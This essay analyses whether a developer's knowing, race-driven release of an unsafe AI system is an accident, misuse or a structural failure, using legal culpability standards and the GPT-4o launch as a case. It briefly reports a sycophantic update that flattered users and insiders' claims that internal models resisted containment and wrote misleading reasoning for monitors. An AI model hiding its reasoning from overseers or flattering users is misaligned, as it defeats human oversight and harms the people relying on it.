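# Is Knowingly Releasing Unsafe AI to Keep Up with Rivals an Accident, Misuse or a Structural Failure?

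## The three categories of AI risk and the case that tests them

Researchers and policymakers commonly sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) into three categories by cause. Accident risk comes from AI systems that malfunction. Misuse risk comes from people who use a working system to do harm. Structural risk comes from pressures on everyone who builds and buys such systems, which may make harm likely whoever is in charge. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Better engineering helps against malfunctions but does little about criminals, and neither engineers nor police can do much about pressure on a whole industry.

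One kind of event does not fit the three categories well. A developer, meaning the organisation that builds an AI system and decides to release it, knows the system is dangerous but releases it anyway because rivals are close behind. It does not want anyone to come to harm. A regulator, judge or board member responding to the release must first decide what kind of event it was, and the three categories call for conflicting responses.

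### Accident and misuse

In early 2019, most discussion of AI risk divided it into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called this a prevailing approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article that is the source of most later discussion of structural risk. Both worked with the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

Accident risk, in their terms, is harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways. Their typical example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. The worry grows as engineers build AI into vehicles and energy systems, because nobody can easily foresee every way a complex, opaque learning system might fail. People who work on accident risk therefore try to make systems interpretable, so that humans can partly understand what an algorithm is doing, and robust, so that an error or a new circumstance does not cause a catastrophe.

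Misuse risk is harm from people using AI unethically, most clearly when their aims are malicious. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention deepfakes (realistic but synthetic images, video or audio) used for political disruption or phishing, and drones used as mobile bombs. Specialists in misuse stress that the same technology can be used for good or bad ends. They discuss reviewing AI research before publication and other ways to keep powerful capabilities away from people who would abuse them.

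"Accident" implies more blame in this vocabulary than in ordinary speech. Dafoe returned to the terms in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020), which describes accidents as unintended harms that the developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented. Dafoe adds that accident and misuse both place responsibility on a person or group who could have averted the harm by being better motivated, more cautious or more skilled.

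### What made the last step likely

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that analysts who use only these two categories tend to look at the last step in the causal chain: the person who misused the technology, or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Their policy proposals then mostly target that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer, with more places to intervene.

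The article uses the outbreak of the First World War as its example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the war because their interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, at a time when many of them were acting defensively and under uncertainty. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so an analyst who looked only for accidents and misuse would not have identified them as a risk.

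The two authors therefore proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how a technology shapes people's incentives and the environment in which they make decisions, and how that environment shapes the technology. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, describe structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do things that result in harm. Structural risk, then, is harm traceable to the incentives and environment in which actors choose, so changing one actor would do little to prevent it.

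The practical difference is whose behaviour would have to change. Someone who calls a harm an accident wants a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Someone who calls it misuse wants to change the wrongdoer's motives or incentives, or cut off their access. Both assume that a single agent could have made the harm much less likely by behaving differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural analysis instead assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone add that many hikers could start the slide, so a warden who relied on restraining hikers would have to restrain every one of them.

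If the problem is industry-wide pressure, the remedy has to change everyone's behaviour in a coordinated way, through shared norms, laws or treaties. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say this requires a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, technical means of monitoring them, and the political means to punish violators credibly. A company can hire a better engineer without any of this. Mislabelling the problem therefore leads to the wrong remedy. If an official blames one developer for a pressure the whole industry faces, the next developer will do the same thing. An official who instead blames the industry for one developer's decision may spend years on a treaty when a fine would have been enough.

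### Two directions of structural cause

Structural causes can run in both directions between AI and its environment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing its environment is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. Better data processing might let one state find and destroy another's hidden missiles and submarines, and a government that feared this would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no AI system were involved in it.

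The environment can also change how people build and use AI. The article's example is Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018. Engineers under career and market pressure had switched off an emergency brake. The competitive pressure is clearer in a military example. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, could see the country adopting autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an operational advantage from acting at machine speed. He knew such systems might cause accidents, but still expected the US decision to depend on what its rivals did.

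Racing between AI developers belongs with these last examples, because the pressure comes from the environment and acts on the people who build the system. *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019), a set of lecture slides, lists "competitive incentives" among eight structural sources of risk, along with high uncertainty and unclear responsibility. The 2020 essay explains that developers who believe they are in an intense winner-take-all race each have a strong incentive to cut corners so that they can develop and release systems faster. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) comes closest to the case in question. As an example of a structural cause, it describes a competitor that releases an unsafe model before thorough testing because of an economic or geopolitical race.

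Kilian adds a separate class for feedback loops, in which the two directions reinforce each other. A race is an obvious candidate, because each early release shortens the time the next developer believes it has, and that developer's haste then affects the first developer's next system.

### A perspective or a third box

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to complement accident and misuse, but it is easy to read them as adding a third category. Clarke and Whittlestone, drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, wrote mainly to correct that reading. They describe structural risk as primarily a way of looking at risks, with no fixed list of members. One can look for structural causes behind any risk, even one that everybody would call an accident. They admit that they had been confused about the category's bounds themselves, and give the example of developers who have incentives to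 skimp on safety mechanisms, which is very nearly the case considered here.

If structure is a perspective rather than a category, it applies to all AI risk, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of that risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contributed to a given risk, and how far changing them would reduce it compared with other measures. Clarke and Whittlestone allow people to define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that they say so and accept vague boundaries. In a later comment under the post, one of them was more doubtful, arguing that things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often a mixture of all three, and that classifying each case by what it "mostly" is leaves "mostly" undefined.

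Researchers have not settled on how to use these categories. Kilian calls structural risks a distinct category but also holds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so the category does little to separate structural risks from accidents and misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It places the pressure to put speed ahead of safety outside all three, as an obstacle to managing risk.

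For a race-driven release, treating structural risk as a third category matters most because it affects who is blamed. Dafoe's 2020 example of a structural problem is the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change. It is hard to fault any one person or group for those outcomes, but applying the same label to a company's decision to release a product starts to excuse the company. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, remarked in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the word "structural" suggests a fault in the structure, with no particular person or organisation in the wrong. A developer under investigation would welcome that label. If structure is treated as a perspective instead of a category, an investigator can find both that competition pushed the developer hard and that the developer was wrong to give way.

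### The test case

In a hypothetical case, a developer has built a powerful AI system. Its safety team estimates a 5% chance of a serious failure if the developer releases the system now, and a 1% chance if it first spends six more months on safety work. A rival will release a competing system in three months, so the developer releases its own now.

Waiting six months would have removed four fifths of the estimated risk, but the developer would have reached the market three months after its rival instead of three months before. Without a rival, it would have waited. This is therefore a race-driven release, meaning one that a developer makes earlier, or with fewer safeguards, than it would if it had no rivals. The example does not specify how dangerous the rival's system is. That matters for the single-actor test, which is whether the risk would have stayed about the same if this one developer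 had behaved differently.

Three features define the case: the developer knew of the danger, did not want the harm, and acted because of competition. If any one of these were missing, the case would be much easier to classify. If the safety team had done competent work and honestly reported that the system was safe, a later failure would be an ordinary accident. If the managers had wanted the system to fail and injure somebody, the release would be misuse. If there had been no rival, a release at 5% would reflect one company's impatience rather than any wider pressure.

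The percentages are made up, but specialists consider the situation a real danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers over several rounds. One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. On average, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The figure is an average of opinions about racing in general, not an estimate of the odds for any single release.

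There are also signs of the first feature, known danger, inside leading companies. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Such fears do not show that either company will release a model its own people consider unsafe, but they make it harder to assume that a developer that did so would be unaware of the risk.

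Each of the three labels seems to fit the test case partly. Any harm would come from a system behaving in a way its makers did not intend, which is the definition of an accident, and Dafoe's later wording allows for a developer that foresaw the failure. But the usual remedy for accidents, a more careful engineer, seems irrelevant when the safety team had already found and measured the danger. Misuse fits if exposing the public to a known one-in-twenty chance of serious failure for commercial reasons counts as using AI unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition could cover this, but Clarke and Whittlestone's shorter one could not, because it requires a malicious purpose. The structural label fits because a rival three months away creates the kind of pressure that the structural perspective focuses on, and other managers in their position might well have done the same, although these managers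 knew the estimate and could have waited.

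## Establishing what the developer knew and why it released anyway

The hypothetical case specifies that the managers had read a 5% estimate, did not wish for harm, and had a rival three months away. In a real case, an investigator should establish how much the people who approved the release knew about the danger, and whether they would have released at that time without a rival, before calling it an accident, misuse or a structural failure. This is hard because companies rarely publish a probability of failure, managers tend to give reasons that suit them, and critics mostly write after the harm.

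Criminal lawyers have more precise terms than AI researchers do for what people knew. One widely taught set comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute wrote for US state legislatures to adopt or adapt. The Code's terms are a good way to state exactly what someone had in mind, even though few AI releases will reach a criminal court and the lawsuits described below are civil ones with their own liability rules.

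### The scale of mental states

The Code recognises four culpable states of mind, which H2O's law-school text *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least culpable as purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts purposely when causing the harm is their "conscious object". They act knowingly when they are aware that the harm is practically certain to follow, whether or not they want it. English lawyers call it oblique intent when the person does not want the harm. Their stock example is a man who blows up an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the crew will die but not wanting them to.

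A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation. A negligent person takes the same kind of risk without noticing it, when they should have noticed. Harm that fits none of the four is, for most purposes, a blameless accident. ("Accident" is a narrower word here than in AI research, where an accident may well be somebody's fault.)

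Small changes to the test case move it up or down the scale:

| Mental state | What the test case would look like |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The managers want the system to fail and hurt someone |
| Knowledge (oblique intent) | The safety team reports that a serious failure is practically certain; the managers regret this and release |
| Recklessness | The team reports a 5% chance; the managers understand it and release without a good enough reason |
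| Negligence | The managers skip tests that any competent developer would have run, and never learn of the 5% |
| Blameless accident | Thorough tests find nothing, and the system fails in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen |

The original test case is therefore one of recklessness if the risk was substantial and unjustified. It falls well short of oblique intent, because a manager who reads a 5% estimate expects that nothing will go wrong. Knowing of a risk is different from knowing that harm will follow, and people often confuse the two in public arguments about AI. "They knew it was dangerous" could describe a manager who had read an estimate of 1% or 99%.

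The Code requires slightly less certainty for knowledge of existing facts than for knowledge of results. Someone counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. If engineers tell their managers that a safeguard very probably does not work, the managers may therefore know under the Code that it is broken, without knowing that anyone will get hurt.

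The difference between risk and knowledge is harder to maintain when a product reaches many people. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT in August 2025. A defect that seriously harmed one user in a million would harm about 700 of them. A developer that had measured that rate could not say who the victims would be, but it would be practically certain that there would be some. It is debatable whether that amounts to knowledge in the legal sense, since every car maker is practically certain that some of its customers will die on the road. An investigator who finds a percentage in a company's files should at least ask what it is a percentage of. In the test case, 5% is the chance of a single event that may never happen, which is very different from a finding that 5% of users would be harmed.

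Much also depends on whether the developer was reckless or negligent. Where a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who never noticed the risk is not guilty. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) draws much the same line in its own model criminal code, where a negligent person is one who was unaware of any risk. This gives developers an incentive to test less, because a company that learns less about the danger looks less culpable than one that tested properly, found a 5% risk and wrote it down. An investigator should therefore treat not testing as a decision in its own right, and ask what the managers expected the tests to find.

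### What competition could justify

Competition matters on this scale because the risk must be "unjustifiable". A surgeon may take a risk far greater than 5% with a patient who would otherwise die without being reckless. Under the Code, a court considers the nature and purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew of, then compares that person with a law-abiding one in the same situation. A rival's imminent launch is part of that situation, so the managers in the test case can admit they knew about the 5% risk and still argue that the race justified taking it. The strength of that argument depends on why the race mattered to them.

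If the motive was profit, the argument for releasing early is weak. The developer gets to market before its rival, and the public bears an extra four percentage points of risk. Managers may also cite the benefit to users of having the product sooner, which is small in the test case because users would have had the rival's product after three months anyway.

Survival is a more sympathetic motive. Managers may sincerely believe that a company that comes second will lose its investors and then its staff, including the safety team. But the public still bears the risk, and a car company close to bankruptcy is not allowed to sell cars with faulty brakes. Claims about survival are fairly easy to check against the company's cash reserves, signed contracts and statements to investors from the same month. If it had told investors that it had funding for two years, a three-month delay would probably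 not have put it out of business.

The third possible motive is a belief that the rival would do worse. This is the only one of the three that appeals to public safety, and it could in principle justify the release. It depends on two claims, that the rival's system is more dangerous and that releasing first will keep that system off the market or make it safer. Suppose the rival's system has a 10% chance of serious failure, independent of the risk from the developer's own system. If the early release persuades the rival to withdraw, the public faces a 5% risk. Had the developer waited, both systems would have come out and the combined risk would have been about 11%. But if the rival releases anyway, going first raises the combined risk to 14.5%, even if the managers were right about how dangerous the rival's system is.

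Investigators should therefore look for evidence on the second claim, that the developer's own launch would have changed what the competitor did. Managers rarely provide such evidence, and showing this is much harder than believing that a competitor is careless. Investigators should also give more weight to reasoning written down before the release than to reasoning that first appears in a press statement afterwards.

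### The record on GPT-4o

OpenAI's GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT from May 2024, is one of the best publicly documented releases that critics have called rushed. The evidence varies in strength and consists of press reports about the launch, OpenAI's account of a later update, and allegations in lawsuits.

The main report on the launch is a July 2024 Washington Post article. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol, designed to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a May date that OpenAI's leaders had set. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from some employees.

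OpenAI disputed the interpretation more than the facts. A member of its preparedness team, which ran these tests, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

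The safety work also extended beyond the single week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers tried to provoke bad behaviour from successive versions of the model between early March and late June. This testing began about two months before the launch but continued for several weeks afterwards. Under the scoring rules that OpenAI published with the card in August, the company could deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards were in place.

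None of this shows that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous. The employees who complained about the haste expected the model to pass its tests, and nobody in the report claimed that the tests had gone badly. According to the report, however, the company set the release date first and left little time to learn anything that might change it. That is closer to negligence than to the knowing release in the test case, where the managers had a bad result in front of them. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, provided that its leaders would have used it.

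Better evidence of doubts before a release comes from the following year, when OpenAI rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

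The company then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". By the Sunday it had changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The decision-makers therefore had a warning and considered it, but it was vague, and most of their other evidence favored release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the episode as a sign of a premature release, which is fair in that a sycophancy test might have caught the problem. It is less clear that OpenAI was in a hurry. The company says it launched because users in the trial liked the model, and its account does not mention a rival. OpenAI has an interest in how it tells this story, although if it had wanted only to protect itself, it would probably have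 left out the testers' warning.

The claim that OpenAI rushed because of a competitor comes from the lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed on 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their son Adam, a ChatGPT user who killed himself in April 2025, aged 16. They accuse OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of launching GPT-4o after removing a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide. They also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat Google, which was due to present new AI products the next day. If that is true, GPT-4o was a race-driven release. Both dates are public, but OpenAI's reason for choosing its date is an allegation.

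OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it.

The tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week in 2024 were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and not for the effect of long conversations on a distressed teenager. The testers' doubts concerned an update that came out about two weeks after Adam Raine's death and cannot have contributed to it. The chronology therefore does not support a single story in which staff warned that GPT-4o was sycophantic, OpenAI released it anyway to beat Google, and people died. The plaintiffs may still prove that OpenAI knew of the relevant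 danger in May 2024, but they will need other evidence. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, made a related point when he declined to halt a separate wrongful-death suit against the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports his explanation that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others.

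The litigation has grown quickly without settling any of this. In February, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve suits, including one by the Raines, who had opposed coordination. The lawyers who requested it allege that OpenAI designed and distributed ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups behind the suits, traces them to GPT-4o. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in proceedings that could last for years. The judge did not approve a leadership team for the plaintiffs until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

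Eight state attorneys general also sued in October, after Florida sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceptively claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse the company of releasing one model after another without enough safety testing. Late in the year, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. An investigator classifying the May 2024 launch in December 2026 could treat the compressed testing as established, but not the motive.

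### Whose knowledge, and when

"Slightly off" looks like a clear warning now that everyone knows what the update did. It would have been much less striking in April 2025, among favourable test results and other comments about tone. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and investigators nearly always know the outcome. The usual precaution is to reconstruct what information the decision-makers had that day, including the reassuring parts, and to ask how many earlier launches had drawn similar comments and gone well.

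Hindsight can also work in a developer's favour. In the test case there is a 95% chance that nothing serious happens. The managers will then look bold and their safety team timid, even though the managers' state of mind at release was the same as it would have been had the release ended badly. A regulator who investigates only the releases that end badly will miss nineteen out of twenty releases like this one.

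A second common mistake is to treat one employee's warning as the knowledge of the whole organisation. The Model Penal Code allows a corporation to count as a "person" where relevant, but a corporation has no mind to inspect, so investigators have to work out which people's knowledge should count. At a company with thousands of staff, somebody will object to almost any launch. Investigators therefore need to establish how specific the warning was, what evidence came with it, whether it reached the people who made the decision, and what they did about it. This is easy in the test case, because the team responsible for safety gave a number to the managers who chose the launch date. The sycophancy warning also reached the decision-makers, but it included no number and did not specify the problem.

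Critics of GPT-4o's release cite William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who spoke publicly about a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch. His remark may be good evidence of the company's habits, but it is weak evidence of what the people who approved GPT-4o knew in May.

The November 2026 reports about unreleased models raise the same questions on a larger scale. Mills's sources said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. Their reasons were that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, while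 others wanted to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and other employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Two dozen people are much harder to dismiss than one, but what they know is not necessarily what the company knows. Public statements by the companies' leaders are probably better evidence of that. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend) had written in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman had called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. These statements would make it hard for either company to claim that it had never noticed the general danger, but showing that its managers knew of a serious risk in a particular model would still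 require proof.

So far these reports concern models that the companies have held back, which is the opposite of a race-driven release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. If either company released one of these models next year, an investigator would want to know what had changed. A technical fix would be a good reason to release the model, but if the company was reacting to a rival's launch date, the release would look much more like the test case.

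### Whether the rival caused the release

Practically every AI developer has a rival when it releases a model, as OpenAI did when it launched GPT-4o, so the rival's existence doesn't prove that competition caused the release. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done without the rival, but the best evidence is a release plan from before the developer heard about the rival's intentions. If the plan allowed six months for safety work and managers cut it to nothing in the week the news arrived, there is little doubt that they were responding to the rival.

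Pressures other than rivalry can produce the same haste. The managers may have promised investors a product by a certain quarter, wanted something to show at a conference, or thought that the safety team was too pessimistic. If the developer also cuts testing short on products that have no close competitor, rivalry is probably not the main explanation. It also matters how far the company brings forward an announcement to upstage a competitor, since a few days may remove hardly any testing time but several months probably removes a lot.

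The Raines' allegation about Google can be tested this way because it includes an earlier plan, news about a rival and a new date. Internal messages could confirm or refute it, and the lawyers in the coordinated suits expect to review terabytes of electronic records. The public evidence is thinner. The 2024 press report describes OpenAI's leaders setting a date in May but doesn't explain why they chose it.

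Experiments might show whether people generally take more risks when they have a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company competing with the other to develop a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

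A player who won or tied could still lose their whole payoff from the game in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe development, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of losing their payoff.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also predicted that a person's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but the effect was not significant. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by a small to moderate amount, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Unsafe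 play was more common at the higher risks according to one caption, but less common according to the discussion.

The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that participants copied their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a participant would choose it next were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the regression controlled for.

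The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Participants who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but the regressions show this mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Even then, the result was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the preregistered type of regression, both the rival's last move (p = 0.057) and the player's position (p = 0.064) narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold.

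The more serious limitation for an investigator is that every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show what any of them would have done alone. The unsafe option also paid more in each round whatever the rival did, which would have tempted plenty of people even without a race. And the players risked only their own winnings, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous system mostly risks harm to others. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of this, and caution against reading the link between one player's move and the next as cause and effect. The experiment is still a reason to check whether a release closely followed a competitor's risky move, but it would not be enough to prove that a particular company released its system because of a rival.

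Competition can also make a developer wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of two firms that can each release an AI system early or late. Either system may turn out to be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be unsafe too, because developers build such systems in similar ways. A firm that releases alone in the early period wins a larger share of the market, but its rival can hold back, run its own imperfect tests and learn from the early release whether the technology is safe.

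Choi and colleagues compare what the competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profits. By that standard, competition sometimes makes both release too early, which is more likely when going first brings a large advantage and when the two technologies are very similar. Competition can also make firms release too late, because each waits to learn from the other's release. For a given first-mover advantage, the firms shift from releasing too early to releasing too late as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. If that likelihood is higher still, neither would release early even if they cooperated. In some cases, each firm rushes only because it expects the other to, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait.

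This result is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it applies quite directly to the test case. A developer that waited six months would have had three months to watch its rival's system in public use. If the two systems were similar, it would have learned a good deal about its own while the rival took the risk. The rival's launch date was therefore a reason to wait as well as to hurry. If the managers' messages show that they considered this and released anyway because they were unwilling to be second, rivalry probably did cause the release. If they never discussed the rival, the investigator should look for another explanation.

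## Testing whether it was an accident

Suppose the system in the test case fails after release and hurts people. The developer will probably call it an accident, which would be correct in the sense that nobody at the company wanted the failure. But many people also take "accident" to mean that nobody was to blame, and that is much harder to say of managers who had read a 5% estimate and released the system anyway.

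### Two meanings of "accident"

An outcome may be called an accident because nobody intended it, or because nobody could fairly be blamed for it. The word has both meanings because the two often go together. A driver who crashes because a tyre bursts neither wanted to crash nor did anything wrong. A driver who crashes while texting did not want to crash either, but is at fault. People call both crashes accidents, so listeners have to work out from the context whether the speaker is excusing the driver.

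Any failure in the test case would be an accident in the sense that nobody sought it. The managers wanted a working product, and a serious failure would damage their business as well as its victims. But it would not be a blameless accident, because the safety team had warned the managers about the danger. Even if the rival's launch justified the risk, their excuse would be that they had a good reason to take it, not that they had no reason to expect trouble.

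Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of accident risk uses "accident" to mean unsought harm. An investigator could therefore correctly record the test case as an accident, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the record that the developer had merely been unlucky.

### The 2023 argument over the word

The AI researcher David Krueger objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a short post on the online forum LessWrong in January 2023. Krueger was mainly concerned with AI that might cause human extinction, and expected developers to release dangerous systems recklessly or negligently unless they were regulated. Krueger argued that calling the result an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Krueger did not accept good intentions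 as an excuse. Krueger also found "misuse" misleading because it suggests that developers set out to cause harm, whereas Krueger thought most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit.

Several commenters replied that they did not understand "accident" that way. John Wentworth associated the word with industrial accidents, and thought these usually come from a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and also blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that when a company releases a product, the word tends to make people ask why the company had not dealt with the problem, but agreed that in other contexts it does suggest that nobody was at fault.

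Steven Byrnes gave the example of someone who drives with their eyes closed for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" crashes through the front door of an IKEA. The word "accidentally" sounds natural there, but nobody would take it as an excuse. Similarly, President Carter's commission on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame in its report.

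Olivier Coutu supported Krueger, writing that road safety specialists were giving up the word "accident" because it sounds like a child's plea after breaking a vase. The US road safety regulator has asked the media and the public since 1994 not to use it for vehicle collisions. Byrnes answered that the child's parent will probably say "you should have been more careful", which accepts that the breakage was an accident but still blames the child.

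Byrnes also wanted to keep the word "accident" because people new to the subject tend to assume, even after repeated explanations, that anyone who warns about AI killing people has a villain in mind. He thought the word made clear that the people who switched the system on did not want it to kill anyone. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident, and that people who use the word often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the result.

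Another commenter proposed "recklessness" or "gross negligence" instead. Rob Bensinger objected that machine-learning researchers who do not feel reckless at work may conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" does not apply to them. The term also encourages people to argue about developers' psychology when they should be examining the AI system. Bensinger thought the main trouble with "accident" was that it sounds minor.

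This is good advice for engineers trying to prevent a failure, because a system's danger does not depend on how its makers feel about it. It helps less with classifying a release, because the same system could fail in the same way whether or not anyone had warned the managers. The investigator needs to show only what people knew and did, not that they felt reckless. But a finding that the managers were reckless will not explain how the system failed, so someone still has to examine the system.

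### What remains in dispute

Once the two meanings are separated, Krueger and the critics would probably agree that nobody in the test case sought the failure and that the managers could still be blamed for it. Byrnes wanted to use "accident" whenever an AI system does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they had been, but promised to add a few words of clarification where the term might mislead. Krueger added a note to the post explaining that the main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed with this objection. For example, if two countries use AI to fight a war and everyone dies in the crossfire, the outcome may be neither.

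The two sides still disagreed about what most people understand by "accident". This is a question of fact, but both argued from examples and their own sense of the language. An official who has to publish a finding can avoid the problem by stating whether calling something an accident excuses anyone.

Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point about blame, but also feared that talk of accidents leads people to think developers simply need to be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. No definition can settle that worry, because someone could accept that the managers in the test case were at fault and still overlook those incentives.

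The hardest disagreement is over known side effects. Bensinger wanted to sort bad outcomes by whether the developers intended them, and Krueger asked whether "intended" meant that they sought the outcome or only that it was a predictable result of their actions. In the test case, the managers knew of only a 5% risk. If the safety team had put the chance of failure at 99%, it would be odd to call the failure an accident, even if the managers had hoped to avoid it. Nobody in the exchange proposed a probability above which "accident" is the wrong word, and there may not be a precise one.

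### How safety engineers define an accident

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defined an accident in 1995 as an undesired and unplanned event that results in at least a specified level of loss. Her full definition, which Ladkin quotes, adds that the event is "not necessarily unexpected". A failure in the test case would therefore count as an accident, because the managers neither wanted nor planned it, even though they knew it might happen.

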